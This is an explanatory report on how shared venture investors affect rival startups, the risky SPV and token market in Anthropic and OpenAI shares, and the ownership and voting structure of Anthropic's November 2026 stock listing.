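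The researchers think that funds pass on what they learn, particularly about product design and how to satisfy the FDA. One person they interviewed said of venture capitalists that "they're reselling what they've learned from other companies to the new company". Patent citations offer some support for this. Competitors cited each other's patents about four times as often after they began sharing an investor as before. Among companies that did not compete, the increase was a little under threefold.

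Nobody observed a leak, though, and funds may have invested in several companies in fields where approvals were getting harder to win. To test for that, the researchers matched companies that acquired a tie with similar ones that never did, and compared the two groups before and after the tie. The companies with ties again did worse, but the result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent.

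### When the fund picks a winner among drug startups

A fund that reveals nothing about a company can still hold it back by refusing to give it more money. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) looked for this in 1,045 drug projects at 481 American startups funded by 764 venture firms. The projects were in Phase I, the first stage of testing in people. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reported that 39 percent of the startups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

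The researchers looked at what a startup did after a competitor made progress with a similar drug. If the two shared an investor, the startup that had fallen behind was less likely to continue with its own drug and to get more venture money. Other funds often did not provide the money instead. Knowledge at Wharton reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

In one case, the venture firm NEA owned part of both Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, which were testing obesity drugs. By December 2012, only Rhythm had reached Phase II trials. NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

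Similarly, some of the surgical devices may be missing because investors persuaded companies to abandon them. Pahnke and colleagues adjusted for how much money each company had raised, but that would not remove this effect.

Intarcia's founders could fairly feel let down, but patients may have lost less than the founders did. Two companies in a patent race can spend heavily on nearly the same drug, and an owner of both has a reason to stop the duplication. Areas of medicine with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, though this is only a correlation.

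Taylor and colleagues also found signs that funds wanted to limit competition. The effects were stronger where few other companies were competing, as one would expect if the fund wanted its surviving drug to have the market to itself. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Li, Liu and Taylor wrote that the harm to competition was limited to markets with few competitors and funds with larger stakes.

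### Evidence that startups gain from a shared investor

Eldar and Grennan reached a more favorable conclusion from a much larger sample of 14,991 startups between 1995 and 2018. An earlier version of their paper, *Common Ownership and Startup Growth*, written with Waldock, also found benefits.

Funds choose their companies, so if startups with shared investors do well, the funds may just be good at spotting promising industries. Eldar and Grennan avoided this problem by using changes in state law. Delaware in 2000, and several other states by 2016, allowed companies to adopt the waivers that protect investors who back similar businesses. A company follows the law of the state where it is incorporated, so two startups in the same industry and the same city could be under different rules.

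After a state changed its law, startups incorporated there became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another company in their industry, or 8 points in the strictest version of the comparison. The researchers estimated the effects of common investment using only the part that the law changes explained. A startup with a common investor raised 1.14 more rounds of funding, a large increase given that the median startup raised two. It was also more likely to go public or be sold, and less likely to fail.

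The method in effect divides the difference between startups under the two sets of laws by the change in common investment. That change was roughly a tenth, so a small unrelated advantage for Delaware companies could look about ten times as large. Common investment may already have been rising a little before the laws changed. The researchers ran several checks, including one with false dates for the laws that showed no effect, but they accept that they can't rule out other causes.

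These benefits went mostly to startups with a venture capitalist on the board, especially one who also sat on other boards. Startups with no venture capitalist on the board gained little or nothing. Eldar and Grennan conclude that directors carry useful information from one company to another. If they are right, an information wall that stopped every leak would also stop directors from helping startups in this way.

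The studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different outcomes. Eldar and Grennan counted funding rounds, acquisitions and listings, while Pahnke and colleagues counted products, and a company can raise more money while launching fewer devices. Eldar and Grennan's larger study also counted any two startups in the same industry as rivals, though many would never have competed for a customer.

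The order of investment matters too. Leccese, an economist, found that startups raised more money when their investor had already backed a company in the same line of business. The companies backed first mostly did worse, unless the second investment came in the same year. Pahnke and colleagues also found that, among surgical device companies, sharing an investor mainly harmed the company that had taken the investor's money first, though this result weakened when they tested all their explanations together.

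### What well-connected funds can do

Venture funds often invest together, which gives them links to other funds' companies. Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2004), in *Who You Know Matters*, an early version of an article published in 2007, tested whether these links help funds perform better. They used data on American venture firms from 1980 to 2003 to map which firms had invested together over five-year periods. One of their measures gives a firm a high score if it has invested alongside other firms that also score highly. They followed each fund's companies for about ten years.

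On average, funds sold or listed 34.2 percent of their companies. The share was about 2 percentage points higher for a fund whose parent firm was one standard deviation better connected. In California, where the network was denser, the gain was about 5 points. A startup's chance of getting past its first funding round, either by raising another or by being sold or listed, rose from 66.8 to 72.4 percent if its lead investor was better connected by the same amount.

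The researchers measured connections before results, so it is unlikely that success created the connections. They also adjusted for experience and past performance, but other investors may still have sought out the best firms for some skill those adjustments missed.

Pahnke and colleagues used the same kind of score to identify the 30 best-connected investors in surgical devices. A first tie to a competitor was associated with 43 percent fewer approvals for companies backed by one of those 30, and 22 percent fewer for other companies. That difference also weakened in their fullest model. But a powerful backer could plausibly help most of its companies and especially harm one whose rival it prefers.

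### How much of this applies to AI labs

Venture funds own very little of the biggest labs. The two lead investors in Anthropic's early 2026 round, the hedge fund Coatue and a Singaporean state fund, were each expected to invest $1.5 billion at a valuation of about $350 billion, for roughly 0.4 percent of the company. An investor of that size cannot stop a lab's research by withholding further money, as NEA could with Intarcia. The drug findings fit the cloud companies better, which own much larger stakes in the labs and supply their computers.

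The 30 percent loss in surgical devices is also a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would suffer. Pahnke and colleagues attribute the loss to the weakness of young companies, which need money badly and cannot control whom their investors back next. In 2024, OpenAI was strong enough to give investors a list of companies to avoid. A smaller lab, such as Safe Superintelligence in its early days, would be more like the device makers.

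The risk of favouritism probably carries over to AI labs. A fund with most of its money in one lab has a reason to help that lab at the expense of another, and it can pass on a price or a release date without having a board seat. Because there are so few frontier labs, even a small piece of news could be useful to a competitor. But the labs have many other ways to learn about one another, particularly by hiring one another's staff, so a leak from an investor may add little.

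Labs have less to gain from the advantages that Eldar and Grennan found. A company that can raise over $20 billion in one round does not need a venture fund's help to raise the next, and a fund without a board seat could not share much through directors.

Connections are more likely to affect which funds get in. In January 2026 Anthropic had not yet decided which investors to admit to its funding round, according to eWeek. When a lab can turn money away, a fund that knows the founders or the lead investors has an advantage. Hochberg and colleagues describe how venture firms invite one another into good deals and expect the favour to be returned, but they did not measure how much such connections help a fund get in.

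An owner of several labs could also want them to race less, since it gains nothing when one of its companies spends heavily to take customers from another. Taylor made this argument about patent races, in which he thinks companies spend more on research than is good for society. Venture funds own too little of the labs to make them slow down. Amazon and Google have more influence, but they also earn money from the labs' spending on computing power.

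## Buying Anthropic and OpenAI shares through intermediaries

Well-connected funds had a chance of joining Anthropic's funding rounds. Individuals with $100,000 to invest and most small funds did not, so many went to intermediaries, who sold them claims on shares that someone else held or said they held. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that these claims might be worth nothing.

### From a shareholder to a crypto token

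The chain starts with a shareholder, usually an employee or early investor who wants cash. In an ordinary startup, the seller sends the company written notice of a real offer, with the buyer's name, the number of shares and the price. The company then has 30 to 60 days to buy the shares itself on the same terms. If it doesn't, the seller can sell to the buyer at that price or higher, as the finance newsletter OnlyCFO explains. Anthropic's rule is stricter because its board must approve the sale.

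The buyer is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). Some SPVs hold real shares. OnlyCFO mentions some that bought Anthropic stock from FTX's bankruptcy estate and then sold interests in it to other people. Others own no shares, only a contract with a recognised shareholder, who stays on the register and promises to hand over the shares or their value later, for example after a listing. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) called such contracts "nearly impossible for issuers to police". They are also risky for the buyer, because the more the shares rise, the more the shareholder would gain by breaking the promise.

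A second SPV may buy a stake in the first. An organiser who knows a shareholder willing to sell may want only a few large investments, so another organiser pools smaller sums and invests them through the second SPV. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that many SPVs marketed as a way to invest in Anthropic held stakes in other SPVs and no Anthropic shares. On 29 May 2026, two and a half weeks after Anthropic's best-known warning, the broker Gracia Group was still listing an order for up to $5 million of Anthropic shares through a two-layer SPV.

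Brokers and online platforms connect buyers with sellers. Forge Global and Hiive run marketplaces for shares in private companies, while Sydecar handles paperwork for organisers of special purpose vehicles (SPVs).

Some investors bought crypto tokens instead, which can be split into very small amounts. An SPV backs some of these tokens, while others are synthetic and only track a price. Even a token backed by an SPV may give its holder no rights in the company. The terms of PreStocks, a crypto platform for startup investing, grant no equity rights, according to *Anthropic Warns Tokenized Stocks Are Void amid Booming Trade in Pre-IPO Tokens* (2026).

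### What $100,000 buys through two SPVs

Fees vary widely. *The battle over SPVs in private markets* (Berger, 2025) cites a Business Insider finding that some AI-focused SPVs charged as much as 16 to 20 percent. Organisers often also take a share of any profit, called carry, which is customarily 20 percent in venture capital. But the order that Gracia Group listed had no management fee or carry, and Augment, the trading platform that published Berger's article, says it typically charges neither.

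Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into an SPV that charges a 16 percent upfront fee. The SPV passes the remaining $84,000 to a second SPV, which charges 5 percent, or $4,200, and buys $79,800 worth of shares. Each SPV also takes 20 percent of any profit on the money it received.

If the share price doubles, the shares are worth $159,600. The SPV that holds them has made $75,600 on its $84,000, so its organiser takes $15,120 and passes $144,480 to the first SPV. The first SPV has then made $44,480 on the investor's $100,000, so its organiser takes $8,896 and the investor receives $135,584. Someone who had bought $100,000 of shares directly would have $200,000.

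| Share price | Direct holding | Through two SPVs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $100,000 | $79,800 |
| Doubles | $200,000 | $135,584 |
| Rises tenfold | $1,000,000 | $544,160 |

The share price has to rise about 30 percent before the investor in the SPVs makes any money. If the gain is very large, the upfront fees matter less and the investor keeps about half the profit.

The example assumes that both buyers pay the same price per share, but they often did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally* reported that Anthropic's February 2026 funding round valued it at $380 billion, and that by April resale prices implied a valuation of $1 trillion. At the April price, $100,000 bought less than 40 percent of the stake it would have bought in the round. Part of the gap reflected Anthropic's rapid growth in those two months. Even so, an invitation to the round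 may have been worth more than avoiding every fee in the example.

### Anthropic's list of eight firms

Anthropic published its stock sale policy on 11 February 2026 and has since revised it. According to Anthropic (2026), any sale of its stock, "or any interest in Anthropic stock", is void without board approval. The company does not let SPVs acquire its stock, and it tells people to assume that any offer of a way to invest, "even on an indirect basis", is invalid.

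On 12 May Anthropic added a list of eight firms that it said were not authorised to sell its shares. Sun's *Anthropic warns investors to avoid certain secondary market sellers* lists them as Hiive, Forge Global, Sydecar, Open Door Partners, Lionheart Ventures, UpMarket, Unicorns Exchange and Pachamama. Afterwards the price of PreStocks' Anthropic token fell by as much as 46 percent. Listed funds that advertised a stake in Anthropic also fell sharply, according to The Next Web.

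Forge said it never handled a sale without the company's explicit approval and was working with Anthropic to get its name removed. Quartz (2026) reported that Forge also added a warning to its Anthropic page. Hiive said that every transfer it had arranged had the issuer's approval. Its chief executive, Sim Desai, complained that Anthropic had not contacted Hiive before naming it. Sydecar described its role as administrative and said that SPV organisers had to confirm they had the necessary consents. Unicorns Exchange called itself a matchmaking service, not a broker, but stopped offering Anthropic shares.

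By the end of May, Anthropic had cut the list to Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama and UpMarket. A later version names only Unicorns Exchange. In May, Anthropic wrote that anyone offering its shares to the general public was "likely either engaged in fraud" or selling something that might have no value. The later version drops the mention of fraud and adds that removing a firm from the list does not mean Anthropic approves of the firm's investments.

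If Hiive and Forge did get approval for every transfer, they had a fair complaint, because Anthropic had listed them with firms that may not have. The shorter list gave buyers little certainty. According to the newsletter FutureParty, Forge and Hiive said Anthropic would still recognise investors who already held its shares. Buyers could not check this against the share register, which is private.

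OpenAI had issued similar warnings in 2025. That July, the brokerage Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI, and OpenAI responded that the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved any transfer. In August it warned that some firms were using SPVs to get around its restrictions. It said it would not recognise such sales and they would have no economic value for the buyer. OpenAI also accepted that not every offer of its equity was a problem, a less absolute position than Anthropic took the next year.

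### Void and voidable sales

A voidable sale is valid until someone with the right to object has a court cancel it. The company can lose that right, for instance if it knows about the sale and treats the buyer as a shareholder for years. A later buyer who paid a fair price and didn't know about the problem may be able to keep the shares.

If a sale of shares is void, the law treats it as if it never happened. The seller still owns the shares, so the buyer cannot pass them on, even to someone who buys in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in 2023 in *XRI Investment Holdings v. Holifield*. The company's agreement declared unapproved transfers void, and the court held that the buyer could not make such a transfer valid by arguing that the company had gone along with it. XRI was a limited liability company, and Delaware gives unusual weight to the contract between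 such a company's owners. A court might be more forgiving about the bylaws of a corporation such as Anthropic.

Buyers might also argue that the restriction didn't bind the original holder of their shares. Axios pointed out that under Delaware law, a restriction adopted after someone has acquired shares binds that holder only if they agreed to it. An early investor who never agreed could perhaps still sell without the board's consent. But a buyer several steps down the chain would have trouble finding out which holder their shares came from and what that holder had signed.

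A buyer whose purchase turns out to be void can still demand the money back from the seller. The Beluga Brief, a newsletter, wrote that many token holders turned out to have "a claim against the platform, not a claim on Anthropic". With two SPVs, the investor has to rely on the first organiser to pursue the second, and the second to pursue the shareholder. If anyone in the chain is bankrupt or dishonest, the investor may recover very little. The original shareholder could end up with both the shares and the buyer's money, at least until someone sues.

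It is also unclear whether Anthropic's rule covers people who join an SPV, since the shareholder on Anthropic's register stays the same. Anthropic's wording about "any interest" in its stock seems intended to cover them, but a judge would have to decide whether it does, particularly if the SPV got its shares with permission.

### Does closing the market protect buyers or shut them out?

Berger argues that companies used to go public after five or six years and now stay private for 10 to 13, so most of the growth goes to billionaires and very large funds. Augment's chief executive, Noel Moldvai, makes the same point about Microsoft and Amazon, which went public early enough for ordinary people to share in their growth. Moldvai concedes that SPVs can be expensive and complicated, but says they are often the only way to invest. Berger writes that when venture capitalists warn people off SPVs,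 they really mean "don't compete with me for allocation".

Augment makes money from this market, but its complaint has substance. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between its February round and its listing in November, and hardly any of that gain went to people outside the round who had followed the rules. The word "ordinary" is the complaint's weak point, because Augment's own disclaimer restricts its investments to accredited (wealthy or professional) investors. SPVs mostly extended access from the very rich to the fairly rich. Tokens were open to less wealthy buyers but gave them the weakest claims.

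Fraud is the companies' better argument. Anthropic warns of sellers who approach strangers, demand cryptocurrency and issue fake share certificates. The SEC brought at least four cases over pre-listing investments between August and October 2026, all of them allegations so far:

- It accused the New York adviser Adit Ventures of misusing clients' money and hiding markups on fund stakes, according to Romero (2026), in *SEC sues Adit Ventures advisor over alleged pre-IPO fund fraud*.
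- It charged a New York resident and three companies over an alleged $74 million scam that sold pre-listing investments to the public, in a notice from the SEC (2026).
- It alleged that Meyer Global Management took at least $1.27 million from SpaceX and OpenAI funds and sent investors false statements, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*, reported that one manager allegedly paid a strip club bill out of a fund after his card was declined.
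- It accused the two top officers of Linqto, a bankrupt platform that had sold over $430 million in investment units, of deceiving thousands of small investors about prices and legal compliance, according to Romero (2026), in *SEC accuses Linqto chiefs of 'Wizard of Oz' investor deception*.

These cases involve sellers accused of lying or stealing, not honestly run SPVs. A blanket ban gives the public a simple rule, since anyone advertising Anthropic shares is breaking it. But it does little to stop fraudsters who never had any shares, and it may drive away the more careful platforms first.

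The labs also want to know who owns them. Anthropic turned down Saudi money when FTX's estate sold its stake, and an SPV could have let the same money in under another name. Berger mentions government contracts as a reason for OpenAI to want to know its real owners. The legal limit on the number of shareholders is a weaker reason to object to SPVs, because an SPV normally counts as one shareholder unless the company knows the SPV exists mainly to evade the limit.

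Some commentators suspected a commercial motive. An opinion article in RealClearMarkets, *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026), claimed that Anthropic restricted resales because they could lower the price of its next funding round. There is little sign that resales had this effect. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, close to what resale prices had implied in April. Still, Anthropic had an obvious interest in investors buying shares from the company rather than from its shareholders.

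### Funds that can hold the shares legally

Small investors could get a stake without breaking any rules by buying into a fund that was open to the public and had bought its shares with the lab's consent. The Fidelity funds that took part in the FTX sale are one example. The ARK Venture Fund, which bought into OpenAI in 2024, accepts small investors but lets them withdraw only at intervals and in limited amounts.

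These funds spread their money across many companies, so a lab's success moves their price only a little. US rules also stop ordinary mutual funds and exchange-traded funds from putting more than 15 percent of their assets into investments they cannot sell quickly, such as private shares.

A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of shares that then trade on an exchange, so its price depends on what people will pay for the fund, not directly on what it owns. In April 2024 Destiny Tech100, a listed fund of private company stakes including SpaceX, traded at more than ten times the stated value of its holdings. Buyers at that price could have lost most of their money even if they were right about every company in the fund. Some listed funds also invest through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), so a buyer has to read the list of holdings to find out whether the fund owns shares or only a claim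 on them.

### What customers received when Anthropic listed

Intermediaries were still selling access in the last days before Anthropic's listing. JonesTrading, a brokerage, was marketing up to $500 million of shares that its clients expected to receive in the offering, for a fee of 3 to 5 percent on top of the offer price. Buyers needed approval from the sellers and from a bank working on the listing. Another seller offered more than $1 billion of existing shares through an SPV, despite Anthropic's ban. *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026) describes both deals, citing Bloomberg.

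Crypto platforms also promised customers the offer price. The day before trading, Binance Wallet opened orders for tokenized Anthropic shares at that price plus a 5 percent fee, and customers committed $500 million within hours. Minutes after trading began, it announced that it had not obtained enough shares and promised to refund everyone and distribute the tokens it did have for free. Anthropic opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, so a customer whose order had been filled would have been about 28 percent ahead after the fee. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO*, noted that Binance Wallet had also cancelled its SpaceX offering in June for lack of shares.

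Other platforms waited until they could buy on the open market. Securitize (2026) announced tokenised Anthropic stock on the first day of trading. Ondo planned a token for investors outside the United States, starting at $1, that would give them neither ownership of Anthropic's shares nor a right to receive any, according to EconoTimes' *Ondo Plans Anthropic Share Token for Nasdaq’s First Trading Day* (2026). By then, anyone who could open an American brokerage account could buy the shares.

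People who had invested through SPVs months or years earlier mostly have to wait. In a normal listing, an SPV's shares turn into ordinary listed shares, but Berger explains that the SPV usually can't sell them for 180 days. For Anthropic, that period would end in mid-May 2027. The organiser then takes any carry and either sells the shares and pays investors in cash or gives them the shares.

Axios predicted in May 2026 that Anthropic would do little to enforce its ban, because fighting small investors in court could have delayed the listing. No lawsuit over a voided Anthropic transfer appears to have become public by early December, and Anthropic may never need to bring one. Once the shares trade freely, a recognised holder can deliver them to an SPV, or pay it their value, without asking the board. Many SPV investors may then be paid as promised. Others will probably learn around then that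 their SPV's organiser never had a claim on any shares.

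## Anthropic's stock market listing: who got shares and who got votes

Investors bought into Anthropic on different terms when it listed in November 2026. Some paid the offer price of $83, others paid a third more when trading opened, and seven technology companies bought through a separate private sale. Almost none of them gained power over Anthropic, because it had divided its stock into five classes and did not sell the two that held most of the control.

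### Who got shares at the offer price

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it settled on 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Including the extra shares that the banks took up, the sale raised $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and selling shareholders received the rest. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea), a consumer guide based on the final prospectus, identifies those shareholders as the seven founders. If they sold equal numbers of shares, each made about $280 million before fees.

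Retail investors (individuals who buy for themselves) got less than 20 percent of the 980 million shares, or at most about $16 billion worth. They applied through brokers such as Charles Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood. Anthropic also offered shares to the public in Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other countries. Applying did not guarantee any shares.

The rest presumably went to institutions such as pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds. In a normal listing, the banks decide how much each client gets, usually after talking to the company, and do not publish the list. Large investment managers in the United States must report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so some names should appear by mid-February 2027. Those reports will not show who was refused shares or who had sold by the end of December.

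Companies going public often use a directed share program, informally called "friends and family" shares, to reserve some shares at the offer price for people they choose, such as customers, business contacts and relatives of staff. Anthropic's final prospectus describes no such program, according to Bercea. That removes the most obvious way for the company to reward its contacts, though one of the banks could still have given a well-connected fund a generous allocation.

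Investors who bought Anthropic shares at the $83 offer price were 34 percent ahead at the first trade, which was at $111.50. By the close on the second day, the price had fallen to $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and their gain had shrunk to about 7 percent. Anyone who had bought at the first trade had lost about a fifth of their money.

The offer price valued Anthropic at either $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion, depending on which shares one counts. The lower figure uses the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale. The higher one, which most newspapers used, also includes options and other promises of shares, for a total of about 18.14 billion.

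### The private sale to seven technology companies

On the day the offering closed, Anthropic also sold 313 million non-voting shares at $83 to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $26 billion in all, a little over a fifth of the $119.5 billion the two sales raised. Google and Nvidia invested about $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion.

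These companies paid the same price as the public, but they knew they would get their shares. They also did not have to sign a lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing, though securities law limits how soon they can resell.

Only about $13.5 billion of the $26 billion was new money. Anthropic already had some claim to the other $12.5 billion. Zinner explains that Google's purchase used up half of the $20 billion in conditional funding it still had to provide, and that AMD's counted towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock. Anthropic got this money at once instead of having to meet conditions for it later.

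Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders signed lock-ups, which end in stages. Staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, equal to almost a third of the shares in the offering. Four releases of roughly the same size follow between 15 December and 2 February, and much larger ones follow after the company reports its annual results. The ordinary lock-up ends by 17 May 2027. The founders and some holders of more than 0.5 percent have agreed to limits that can last until 18 November 2027. Bercea lists earlier end dates tied to quarterly results, so most of these holders may not have to wait that long.

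### Five classes of share

Anthropic called its structure "novel" in the registration statement. Most companies with special founder shares have two classes of stock, or three.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
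| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Staff other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Issuing more of them spreads the same 49.9 percent of the vote over more shares, so the founders lose no voting power when Anthropic raises money.

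Class N shares, which carry no votes, keep the companies that sell Anthropic its chips and computing power from voting. A Class N share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would therefore gain votes. This would dilute the votes of other Class A shareholders but not those of the founders.

Class F is a single share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The seven founders will always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains or leaves. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

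Class T is also a single share. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and no vote on other general matters.

Class E gives staff their first formal vote beyond any that comes with ordinary shares they own. In September, before the details were public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, a holder who joins a competitor loses that vote. The holder loses no money, because the shares have no economic value, but the rule stops a rival's employees from voting on Anthropic's affairs.

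Anthropic has also kept votes away from several charitable holdings. It put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Two charities that hold shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to cast their votes. Rijo found both proxies among the exhibits to the registration statement. A charity that came to think Anthropic was doing harm could still sell its shares once any restrictions ended, but it could not take back its votes and use them against him. The proxies change little while Class F decides most questions, but they would matter more if the founders were deadlocked or had mostly left.

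### What 1 percent of the Class A shares can decide

Subtracting the partners' known Class N holdings from the total leaves roughly 9 billion Class A shares. A pension fund that wanted 1 percent of them would have to spend about $7 billion to $8 billion at the offer price. It would get about half a percent of the general vote, because the Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of that vote.

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in that vote. The founders' share has a majority by itself, so the fund cannot change who wins those seats even if every other Class A shareholder votes with it. The fund has no vote on the other four directors, whom the Trust elects. A merger or a change to the charter also normally goes to a general vote, which the founders win if they vote together. Anthropic warned in the registration statement that Class A shareholders "generally will not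 be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

The fund's votes would count in a few situations. If the founders were deadlocked, their 50.1 percent of the vote would follow the Class A result, and the fund would in effect have 1 percent of the whole vote instead of half a percent. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on a charter change that would worsen that class's rights. And if Class F lapsed, Class A would decide the general vote.

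A much smaller shareholder can sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, which may matter more. This requires a stake of $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. Such a suit would be hard to win, since courts usually give directors wide discretion in balancing that purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

The founders have more than 50.1 percent of the general vote because they also own ordinary shares. Each has about 240 million of these Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together they own roughly 18 percent of the class, which would give them about 59 percent of the general vote if they all voted the same way. If they give away 80 percent of their shares as promised, they would have about 52 percent, unless they keep the votes as Amodei has with the two charities.

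### Amazon's 14.6 percent and its 12 percent cap

Zinner reported that the final prospectus lists Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Both are below the earlier projections of 14.7 and 13.7 percent, at least partly because Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned. These figures exclude the extra shares that the banks bought, which reduce both stakes a little further. At the offer price, Amazon's holding was worth about $160 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

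Amazon's 14.6 percent stake is above the 12 percent cap that Rijo found, most likely because the two figures use different totals. The 14.6 percent is a share of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or about 1.93 billion shares. The same holding is 10.6 percent of the 18.14 billion shares that include options and promised stock. Contracts often measure caps against this larger total, so Amazon could be within its limit, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

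Google's stake is about 9.8 percent on the fuller count. Its $10 billion purchase in the private sale accounts for less than one percentage point of that, so most of the stake came from earlier investments, when Anthropic was far cheaper.

Neither company can use its shares to vote on Anthropic's ordinary business, so they can only put pressure on Anthropic through their supply and funding contracts or through conversation. If all shares had equal votes, the two companies together would have 28 percent of the votes, more than twice the founders' roughly 13 percent.

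### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

Anthropic created Class T in 2023, when it closed its third large funding round. It wanted directors who would weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders' at "key junctures", when its decisions might have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees receive pay but no shares.

The Trust currently has four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's leaders picked the first trustees, but neither the founders nor the other shareholders elect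 their successors.

The Trust's right to choose four of seven directors does not always give it four votes on the board. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed only three directors elected by the Trust, with its fourth seat vacant: Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft executive Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have won if the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

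Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected Razavi to the board. The general vote now fills every seat that the Trust does not, so the founders control the one seat that these outside investors used to choose.

It is harder to establish who can overrule the Trust. The lawyers who designed it wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders would be a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. On loops' reading, the charter in force in October gave shareholders no such power, so that power had to be in the trust agreement, which was then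 private.

Anthropic published that agreement with its registration statement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the statement that the founders and staff together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the main power to check the trustees has moved from investors to people who work at the company. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in November 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff may be able to do something similar by voting.

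### Does the structure protect the mission or the founders?

The case for the structure starts with the founders' small stake in Anthropic. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 percent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. If all shares had equal votes, outside investors could have replaced the whole board and told the new one to put sales ahead of safety. Investors may well want that, since the company has around $900 billion in spending commitments to cover. The founders' promised donations would have reduced their voting power further. Class F lets them give away most of their wealth without giving control to whoever buys the shares, so they have less reason to keep their money.

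Class N and Class T would provide much of this protection without Class F. Class N already takes away the votes of Amazon, Google and the other partners, and Class T keeps a majority of the board outside shareholders' control. Class F adds control of the other three seats and a veto over mergers and charter changes. It may also stop outside shareholders from joining together to abolish the Trust. Preventing this is the best argument for Class F, because a trust that investors could dissolve would offer little protection in a serious dispute.

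The argument against this arrangement is that it protects the founders as well as the mission. Class F has no expiry date and would remain in place even if four of the seven founders left. If a simple majority of the remaining three can decide how the share votes, two people could then control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Two of the founders are brother and sister, and both sit on the board. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.25 percent of Anthropic.

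The founders also face financial pressure. At the offer price, each had about $20 billion in Anthropic stock and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80 percent. Their staff own shares too. If the trustees chose directors who wanted to slow the company down at great cost, the people able to overrule them would have a lot of money to lose. They might still support the trustees, since many joined because they worry about AI, but the structure does not require them to.

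Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust would try. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI research, which partly supports his view. But trustees from outside the field are less likely to be old friends of the founders, and it was fair to complain that some earlier appointees were.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when Anthropic's mission conflicts with its business. The Trust formally can, by replacing the directors it elects. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can also stop some company decisions. No public dispute between the trustees and the founders has yet tested either power. The structure strongly protects against outside shareholders, but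 protection against the founders' mistakes depends on trustees and staff who have not had to oppose them.

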